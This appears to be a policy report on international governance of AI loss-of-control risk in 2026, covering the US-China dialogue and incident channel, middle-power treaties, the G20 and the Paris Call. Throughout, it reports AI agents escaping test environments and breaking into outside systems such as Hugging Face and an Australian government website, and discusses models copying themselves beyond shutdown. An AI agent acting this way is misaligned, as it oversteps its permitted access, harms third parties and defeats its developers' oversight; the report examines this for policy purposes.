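At a summit in Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this position. The leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* noted that nobody knew whether further talks would follow. The statement was valuable, but it concerned the use of weapons, not AI systems that escape their developers' control.

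AI was expected to be on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and three Americans had made an unofficial visit in April to discuss loss of control. After Trump's visit, his officials listed many results, including the sale of 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed exports of American poultry, but AI does not appear in The Telegraph India's summary of the list, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal*. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which collects specialists' views, found the promise of the newly announced channels for dialogue uncertain.

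Reuters had reported by July that the American and Chinese governments planned an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, prepared for it in about eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he also wanted the two sides to agree on the leading AI dangers, and his first example was "uncontrollable agents". This was the closest any American official had come to putting loss of control on the bilateral agenda.

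Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, the week of the Security Council meeting on AI. The White House announced two results on AI, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes:

- a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November
- a bilateral communication channel for incidents

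The Chinese release, summarised in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), closely matches this. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Officials described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Bessent had mentioned agents that nobody can control, and Xi spoke of keeping AI development under human control. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries would jointly prevent "misuse and abuse". The governments do not share a name for the subject either. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the White House announced both would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

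On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

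Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention the dialogue or the channel, and the US government had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session.

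Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If the Chinese government understands the agreement the same way, it goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, who would monitor it, or which operations are "major".

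In two and a half years, the two governments have moved from complaints in Geneva to a standing dialogue, which is nominally agenda stage 4. They have done so without accepting any limit on what their companies build.

### What an incident is, and who answers the phone

Neither the United States nor China has published a definition of an AI incident, whereas both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear explosion was. Stephen Wu, an investor, wrote to the news agency AFP asking whether the plan would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that without a threshold, nobody would know when to use a hotline.

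The summer's events show how much the definition affects what governments must report. OpenAI's agents broke into a US-based company, so under a rule limited to cross-border attacks the United States would have had nothing to report to China. Under a rule covering any escape from a test environment, it would have had to report that breach, and probably those at Anthropic and Meta as well. American officials would then have been telling their main rival about weaknesses in their most valuable companies. A narrow definition is easier to agree on, but it would miss the early warnings that make a channel useful for managing loss-of-control risk.

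Nobody has said who would staff the line. Bessent and He, who negotiated it, both deal mainly with economic policy. According to Brookings, the Treasury also leads parts of the American framework for frontier models, along with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, so it might staff the American end. Its officials can coordinate across government but do not test models themselves. The technical institute that tests them has only a consultative role in the framework. The framework is also voluntary, so American officials might learn of an incident late, or from the press.

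A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often treated such calls as a favour they can withhold when relations are bad, and an AI incident could easily damage relations.

These gaps can be filled. A useful first version of the channel would need a short list of reportable events, a time limit, a named office in each capital, and regular test calls. If the two governments publish none of these in 2027, they will still have only a promise to talk.

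### What Washington and Beijing want from everyone else

Trump's government opposes global governance not only because it dislikes the UN but also because it believes that the United States leads in AI and that the lead protects Americans. After Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that the lead was a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent argues that American companies' technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers are using. On this view, a world body with authority over American laboratories would give rivals a say in American security.

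Bessent has also suggested holding companies responsible under national law as an alternative to global rules. He blamed OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", for the Hugging Face breach, and said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". If American courts and regulators held companies responsible, the companies would have a strong reason to be careful, and nobody would need a treaty.

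This position is coherent on threats from abroad but much weaker on loss of control, because a technological lead does not protect a country from its own systems, and the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 were American. Liability also applies after the damage is done, and it serves foreign victims badly. To get compensation for the intrusion into its website, Australia's government would have to go to court, either at home or in the United States.

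The United States does cooperate internationally on AI, but through groups it convenes. Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, and 34 other countries joined it in a statement on AI and growth, according to Brookings. When all UN members met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue in July, the White House sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

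China's government presents itself as the supporter of global institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to set it up. (Asia Times, probably leaving out China, counts 28 partner nations, mostly from the Global South.) Chinese officials plan to put the headquarters in Shanghai and describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

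This appeals to governments that want technology and training, which China is offering while American policy concentrates on trusted partners. It would do little to prevent loss of control. An accompanying Chinese action plan lists "security governance" as one of eight areas of cooperation, but nothing officials have announced would oblige a Chinese developer to test a model, report an incident or stop a training run.

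Xi has not offered to slow Chinese development either. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, read the September summit as a sign that neither government intends to slow down. If China believes it is behind, it has an obvious reason to refuse a pause, which would preserve the American lead while American chip controls already hold Chinese companies back. Trump suspects that the Chinese want a pause because they are behind: "They want to stop our progress." Each side therefore sees a limit on development as a trick by the other, although both can accept a phone line.

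Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. He also called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The record so far supports both points.

### The complaint about a two-country monopoly

Governments outside the bilateral talks have reasons to object even if the talks succeed. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, accepts that a channel may prevent miscalculation between the two powers, but points out that it includes no one else. It worries in particular that if American and Chinese officials privately settle what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability, other countries may have to accept the result as a finished standard. García Herrero calls the exclusion of all countries but two the "N-2 problem".

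Australia could reasonably make this complaint, because a direct line between the US and Chinese governments would not have alerted it to the OpenAI agent that entered one of its government websites.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both sides of this dispute. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a committee of 18 countries. The non-nuclear states then won changes, including regular conferences to review the treaty and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Most countries eventually joined, so two rivals can draft a treaty that works for many others. But India still refuses to join, and the disarmament promise remains a source of resentment.

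India has not fully aligned itself with any camp on AI. It belongs to Pax Silica but has stayed out of China's new organisation, and it did not sign the Call for Control. The Tribune argues that competition between the United States and China for markets gives India some influence, which it should use now, before the two agree on definitions without it.

### What middle powers can use

The argument for middle powers moving first is that the United States and China may take years to agree. In the meantime, a group of willing countries could write and test standards, and have a working system ready when a worse incident changes minds in Washington or Beijing. This approach is consistent with Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting. It would rely on the middle powers' markets, their place in the chip supply chain, and their numbers.

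The supply chain looks like the most powerful of the three. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Nuclear goods under export control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Whoever controls chip sales can therefore attach conditions to them. Belfield proposes an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement barring uncertified countries from importing the most advanced chips.

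Several of these companies are in middle powers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. But the governments concerned are not acting together. Japan and South Korea did not sign the Call at its launch. Germany and Kazakhstan did, and both have also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the same supply chain. Belfield's scheme builds on existing American export controls, so it assumes the United States takes part. He also concedes that his scenarios would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for chips.

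The number of supporting governments matters less here than it did for the landmine ban. Support for the Call has grown quickly, but neither of the two states that matter most has signed it.

Many middle powers also want access to models from the companies they would be regulating. The European Council on Foreign Relations argues that their first priority should be guaranteed access to frontier models, which they need for economic growth and defence against cyberattacks. It proposes that a club of middle powers, including the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, pool the cost of developing their own models. This could reduce their dependence over time, but it would also add another developer to the race, which does nothing in itself to prevent loss of control.

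Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most respected government tester of frontier models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, in The Business Times, cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. According to an Armenian press account of Burnham's week in New York, this was because the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that they did not threaten American systems. If so, a middle power with first-rate technical staff lost access because of a decision made in Washington.

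Governments can cooperate on some things without anyone else's permission. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reported that, after the Call, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will develop compatible security standards, share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence group, and consider exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the Call as a promising sign that middle powers are building such networks, and says it is regrettable that Britain did not sign it.

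### An agreement without Washington or Beijing

Suppose the Call's supporters turned it into a treaty, but neither the United States nor China joined. The treaty would require developers to let independent evaluators test frontier models before release, require governments to report serious incidents to one another, and allow inspectors to visit data centres.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. But a government can regulate what happens on its own territory, including what foreign companies sell there, so a treaty could also affect companies from states that have not joined it if they sell in states that have.

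| Case | Could the treaty reach it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere trains a frontier model in Canada | Yes | Canada can require testing and admit inspectors |
| OpenAI sells a new model in Germany | Mostly | Germany or the EU can make testing a condition of sale, but the company could stay away |
| A Chinese developer publishes a model for anyone to download | Barely | Signatories can regulate businesses that use it, but nobody can recall the copies |
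| Agents in a test in California break into an Australian website | Only afterwards | Australia can investigate the break-in, but inspectors could not have entered the laboratory |
| Washington or Beijing tells its companies to speed up | No | Neither has accepted any duty |

The fourth case is the most important for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would have come too late. Misuse by customers mostly begins after release, which is one reason market rules suit misuse better than loss of control.

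Signatories could try to extend the treaty's reach by setting stricter conditions of sale. American drug regulators already inspect factories abroad and can keep out the products of a company that refuses. Similarly, the treaty's members could admit a company's models only if it gave independent evaluators access to its internal tests, wherever in the world it ran them. Few companies would want to lose access to the EU's roughly 450 million fairly wealthy consumers. But the American government could forbid its companies to comply, and its reported instruction on sharing models with Britain suggests that it might.

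A trade penalty like the one in the Montreal Protocol would probably backfire. The main producers of CFCs signed that protocol, so countries that stayed out would lose access to the chemicals. With AI, the countries outside the treaty would own the products. If Norway and Kenya refused to trade in AI with the United States and China, they would mainly cut off their own hospitals and businesses.

A treaty without the United States and China could still be worth having. It would produce trained evaluators and a tested form for reporting incidents, and companies might apply its procedures everywhere to avoid running two systems. It would also give both countries a finished agreement to join. But it could not stop a dangerous training run in either country, and its supporters would be misleading people if they claimed it could.

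### The case for including everyone

Supporters of universal membership first argue that it is fair, because people in Barbados or Nepal would have no say in a decision to train a dangerous system but would bear the consequences. The UN Panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security also supports universal membership.

Supporters of including every government also argue that partial agreements leave gaps. If 30 countries adopt strict rules, a company could train its models in a country that has not, and governments that want investment would have a reason to invite it. Rules that applied everywhere would close this gap. Governments may also enforce a rule more willingly if they helped to write it, since they can defend it at home as their own. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, because many states have helped to write treaties that they later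 ignored.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for universality, though universal membership came late. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that poorer countries would pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. Both joined after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries change their industries, and every UN member eventually ratified the protocol. Money did at least as much as legitimacy to bring China and India in, so the $3 billion fund that António Guterres has proposed for AI capacity may matter more to universal membership than any wording about control.

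The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. Several experts at a discussion that Brookings helped to organise later that month saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. Governments put help with developing AI first, so loss of control has to compete for time at the Dialogue. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

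Much of the disagreement between the three positions disappears once the measure under discussion is specified. Two governments are enough to set up a hotline between themselves. A few dozen countries with large markets and good technical institutes can write standards for testing. Any limit on training the most powerful systems needs both the United States and China, whoever else signs. Help for countries without AI expertise needs donors and recipients, which in practice means something close to the whole UN. Advocates can therefore work through several forums, but they should avoid asking any of them for something its members cannot deliver. The Call for Control has this weakness, because it asks for an institution that could verify what happens in frontier laboratories, and almost none of those laboratories are in its signatories' countries.

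### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20 falls between these options. Its members include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, the EU and the African Union, so one meeting includes both AI powers and most of the important middle powers, and gives poorer countries some representation. But Singapore, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

Burnham told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reported. He presented Britain as an honest broker and took the response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). In that response, small G20 working groups settled principles that each country put into its own law. The same approach to AI would mean common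 standards without a world regulator, which might be easier for Washington to accept.

The comparison has limits. By the time G20 leaders met in 2008, banks were already failing and every large economy was losing money. Most governments also had financial regulators with legal powers and trained staff. Few have anything similar for frontier AI, and its harms so far are small by comparison. But officials have had a clear warning about AI. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that, although it remained "highly uncertain", AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

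The leaders' summit that is meant to agree the compact will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham wants international work to begin at once, without waiting for the summit, and has set up a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

The G20 has discussed AI for a decade. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) reviewed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that governments never described AI in them as a race or a rivalry. Japan's presidency produced non-binding principles on AI in 2019, and later hosts added subjects such as workers' rights and bias in hiring. This record is a good sign for cooperation, although the cooperative language committed governments to little, and they were competing hard on chips throughout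 the later years. Loss of control is not among the subjects he describes, so Britain would be asking the G20 to take up something new.

American participation is the harder problem. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and did not join its declaration, which treated AI mainly as a matter of development. The United States has not abandoned the G20, though, since it holds the presidency in 2026 and has made AI a focus. Burnham's government has tried to stay close to Washington, and announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States on the day of his UN speech. According to the Armenian account, a person familiar with the government's thinking said it worried that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House. That may explain why Britain did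 not sign the Call. In the same account, Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who has worked on AI at the UN, warned that France, Canada and the EU might push Britain aside.

Burnham's advisers seem to know how difficult this is. A senior figure familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain would need something like a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers (Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises the article in Greek). Such a coalition would avoid the consensus problem but lose the G20's main advantage, which is that the United States and China are both members.

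As of 5 December 2026, the next test is the G20 leaders' summit, due on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Xi has said that he intends to attend, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). According to Enikos, Burnham will probably not press his plan there and will start private talks instead. The G20's foreign ministers left Atlanta on 31 October without a joint text, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, and their host issued a summary in his own name, as The Rio Times' *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026) reported. If the leaders also leave without a joint text, the most recent G20 leaders' declaration with both American and Chinese support will still be the one from Rio de Janeiro in November 2024.

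## Should AI companies and campaign groups be in the room?

Governments that meet to discuss AI also have to decide whether to admit companies and campaign groups. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and without them officials would be negotiating about systems they know little about. But the companies would be advising governments that may have to restrain them. Campaign groups have no product to protect, but they are unelected and disagree about which dangers matter most.

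### What companies know and can do

Companies have information that governments lack. Stanciuc reported that, after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI confirmed its agents had also played a part in a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a library of shared code for programmers. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. A victim can reconstruct an agent's actions, as Hugging Face did, but usually cannot tell why the agent took them. The UN Panel did not decide whether carelessness or misaligned goals had caused the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI presumably has much of the evidence that could settle the question.

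Companies can also act faster than diplomats. Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that Dario Amodei promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe.

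All three company heads who spoke that day had a commercial interest in how governments respond. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face depends on open models, told the Council that the greatest danger was unequal access to AI, both between attackers and defenders and between large companies and everyone else. Amodei predicted that within a year or two, perhaps less, AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres. Diplomats may take this as a warning, but it may also encourage investors to buy shares.

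It is therefore reasonable to suspect that such warnings are marketing when they are forecasts, which nobody can yet check and which make the product sound powerful. There is much less reason to suspect reports of incidents. OpenAI risked lawsuits by admitting that its agents had broken into another company, and Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, published its own timeline.

### Is the race a choice?

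Many company heads say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. Bengio told the Council that the race is "the product of choices" made by the companies themselves. Altman's testimony supports him, because a company that has slowed down once can do so again. Scott Bessent has made the same point about the laboratories.

The companies can reply that a firm that stops alone may hand its lead to a less careful rival. Disagreement within the industry makes this reply more credible. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Each side's position also suits its business. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train their models, so it would lose orders in any slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading developers, and a slowdown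 that applied to everyone might help them stay ahead.

Bengio is right that each company can slow down, but as the companies argue, one company's restraint may not make the world much safer. Diplomats could test the companies' sincerity by asking each to promise in writing what it would do if its competitors slowed down, and to specify which competitors and how anyone would verify it. Governments would need to take part, because competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back products could break competition law.

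### How companies influence the rules

Heads of AI companies had unusual access to government leaders in 2026. They met leaders at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, and Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Trump and Xi met the next day and then attended a White House dinner with Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Company executives also sat on the 39-member advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023, according to The Straits Times.

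Access doesn't prove influence, and governments often have good reasons to consult an industry. The risk is greatest when companies help design the measurements governments will use to judge them. The common standards Altman requested are an example, because his staff know better than any official which standards OpenAI would already meet. The Indian Express reported that Altman himself said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. To follow that advice, governments would need their own experts to check the companies' proposals.

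### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, whose text is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency described it as the first declaration to contain companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Companies had also made commitments in Seoul, but in a separate document from the one ministers signed, whereas in Paris company heads and heads of government signed the same document.

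The published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. ABC Color reported that executives of seven companies attended, which may explain the lower count in some press reports. By the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI companies, according to dpa-AFX.

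The main commitments in the Dutch version are:

- Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including "loss of control". They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate".
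- Developers will build in ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use".
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting dangers without fear of retaliation.

The signatories also saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing information about serious ones, including "AI control incidents". They promised only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help.

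The Paris Call names loss of control outright, unlike the Bletchley Declaration and the Call for Control. The promise on training and internal use also fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, and it matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But developers promised to shut down only operations "within their control". That would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, one of the cases that most worry people who study loss of control.

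Parts of the text reflect the companies' interests. Governments recognised the need for clear liability when AI causes large-scale damage, partly to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". The developers acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open models, but added that the benefits of open development must be preserved. That suits Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which publish or host such models. The text also includes most of what Altman and Amodei had asked of the Security Council, such as common testing standards and incident reporting, but not the licences for frontier AI that Bengio had asked for.

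This is only suggestive, because many governments do not want licences either, and Bengio's organisation LawZero backed the declaration. Still, when companies must sign a text, negotiators have to leave out anything those companies would refuse. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the red-lines call, said the declaration lacks teeth.

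Despite the declaration's mild wording, Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, although Bessent took part in the discussion. At Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. If the EU adopted that rule, Google and Meta would have to choose between accepting the principles and leaving one of their largest markets. But the principles would first need more precise wording, because a company can't be held to a requirement that applies only "where appropriate".

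### Campaign groups at the summits

Campaign groups depend on the host for access. Britain limited attendance at Bletchley, leaving room for only a few. They included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which worry about human extinction, and the AI Now Institute, which focuses on corporate power and present harms. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say while a few large companies had a lot.

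The French hosts of the 2025 summit admitted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* judged that this made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, was pleased that the final statement mentioned the integrity of information, but complained in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* that it contained no concrete measures. Groups worried about loss of control did worse, since the statement left the subject out. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the organisers also gave companies no place on the programme to report on their Seoul promises. Campaigners therefore had less opportunity to question the companies in public, even though more of them could attend.

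In 2026 advocates had their own safety session in New Delhi, and anyone could send written recommendations to the UN's Geneva meeting. The Paris meeting in November returned to a small, selected group. The Canadian list of signatories includes LawZero and three other organisations specialising in AI safety or security policy. Pause IA, which wants a treaty to stop the AI race, called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). Hosts tend to invite experts who can help with a text and leave out people who object to the whole approach.

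### Lessons from other negotiations

Research on other fields suggests that campaigners should not assume that being admitted to a meeting gives them influence. Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, who compared environmental negotiations, criticised earlier studies for treating participation as proof of influence. They looked for evidence that delegates had changed their positions or the text because of what a group did. Jonas Tallberg, Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental groups that dealt with five international organisations. They found support for the idea that officials give access to groups that bring useful information, and that such groups gain influence in return. This evidence is weaker because the groups rated their own influence, although the researchers also interviewed officials.

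Outsiders can contribute both during treaty talks and afterwards, as the landmine campaign did. It had observer status at the Oslo talks in 1997, so its members could speak and lobby delegates but not vote. After the treaty took effect, the campaign published yearly reports on whether governments were complying, a job many diplomats would find awkward.

Two treaties set different precedents for involving companies. Governments that have joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty must protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and under the treaty's guidelines, officials should meet tobacco firms only when strictly necessary. Chemical companies helped governments prepare the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some opened their plants for trial inspections, which helped negotiators write rules that would not expose trade secrets.

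Like chemical companies, AI developers make useful products and have facilities that inspectors would need to enter. But chemical companies had little interest in making the weapons that governments were banning, while AI developers want to build the systems that might escape control. Their engineers could help design inspections, as the chemical industry's did, but governments have more reason to keep AI developers out of decisions about what to prohibit.

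### Enforcing existing law instead

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch would rather see companies face prison terms and fines in the billions under existing law than join negotiations. Cash.ch reported that his organisation warned of time-consuming sham solutions when the Call for Control came out. The most relevant European law is the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

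These laws are weaker than he suggests. The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only a company with sales of more than €33 billion could therefore be fined €1 billion, and the Act does not provide for prison sentences. Laws against computer attacks mostly punish people who break in knowingly. If an AI agent breaks in during a test without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it.

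Supporters of international talks also reply that national enforcement can't reach every developer. The EU can fine a company only if it sells in Europe. No European or American prosecutor can do much about a laboratory in China if the Chinese government protects it. The rivalry between the United States and China also makes each government reluctant to prosecute its own developers.

Even so, enforcement could begin immediately, and the American government does not reject it on principle. President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice". Investigations would also help diplomats, because prosecutors and regulators can compel a company to hand over records it might otherwise keep private.

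Heavy penalties may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Aviation authorities deal with this by separating safety investigations, which look for causes, from legal proceedings about blame. For AI, governments could be more lenient with developers that report promptly and reserve the harshest penalties for concealment. Spielkamp's threat of prison would then encourage reporting.

### Who can help, and when

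| Stage of a negotiation | What companies can do | What campaign groups and independent experts can do | Who should be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Report incidents publicly | Raise dangers that hosts and companies neglect | Sponsors, from decisions about the programme |
| Gathering evidence | Hand over logs and test results | Check the companies' evidence and methods | Anyone who wants a veto over the findings |
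| Designing tests and inspections | Explain what is feasible; allow trial inspections | Supply evaluators whom the companies do not pay | Companies, when officials choose the final tests |
| Setting limits and penalties | Submit written evidence for publication | Submit written evidence for publication | Both, when governments bargain |
| Adopting the text | Sign separate pledges | Observe and report to the public | Both, when governments decide |
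| Checking compliance | Admit inspectors and report incidents | Publish their own monitoring; help whistleblowers | Companies, when officials judge their conduct |

Companies should be kept out of the room when governments set limits and penalties, because that is when their information is least needed and they have the most at stake. Officials will still have factual questions, such as how long it takes to stop a training run. They can put these to the companies in writing and publish the answers, so that rival firms and independent experts can correct any errors.

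Campaign groups should not be present when officials share details of an unfixed weakness in a model, because a leak could help attackers. They should also stay out of a US-China incident channel, which depends on each side trusting the other to keep information confidential. In other meetings there is less reason to exclude campaigners than companies, and if a host excludes only campaigners, officials will have nobody to challenge what the companies tell them.

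Separate documents also let ministers and companies each go as far as they are willing to without needing the other's signature, as they did in Seoul. A joint document like the Paris Call does not. Switzerland, which will have corporate sponsors for the Geneva summit in June 2027, could use separate documents too, and publish a list of the companies that helped pay for the event or commented on the draft declaration.

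## Which way of describing the risk persuades governments, and can alarm backfire?

Companies and campaigners who speak to governments have described the danger in six main ways, in terms of human extinction, safety, national security, human control, documented incidents, and superintelligence. Officials tend to listen when a description fits their own job and their government's aims. Researchers know a fair amount about how these descriptions affect the public, less about how they affect legislators, and almost nothing about how they affect diplomats.

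### Six descriptions and who accepts them

| Description | Officials it reaches | Officials it puts off | Official texts that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | British parliamentarians; Rishi Sunak in 2023 | President Trump's government; governments that put access first | None of the four summit texts; Bletchley came closest with "catastrophic harm" |
| Safety | Science and technology ministers; safety institutes | Vice-President Vance; hosts seeking investment | The Bletchley and Seoul texts |
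| National security | Defence and intelligence officials; the White House | Chinese officials, when it means containing China | US Executive Order 14409; the name of Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Human control | Xi Jinping; Nordic leaders; disarmament diplomats | Few, because it can mean several things | The Call for Control; the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons |
| Documented incidents | Members of both US parties; Security Council members | Governments that would have to report on their own companies | The UN Panel's September 2026 brief; the Call for Control; the Paris Call |
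| Superintelligence | Some British, Canadian and American legislators | Officials who think it is science fiction | A proposed British amendment; Trump's renaming order, in another sense |

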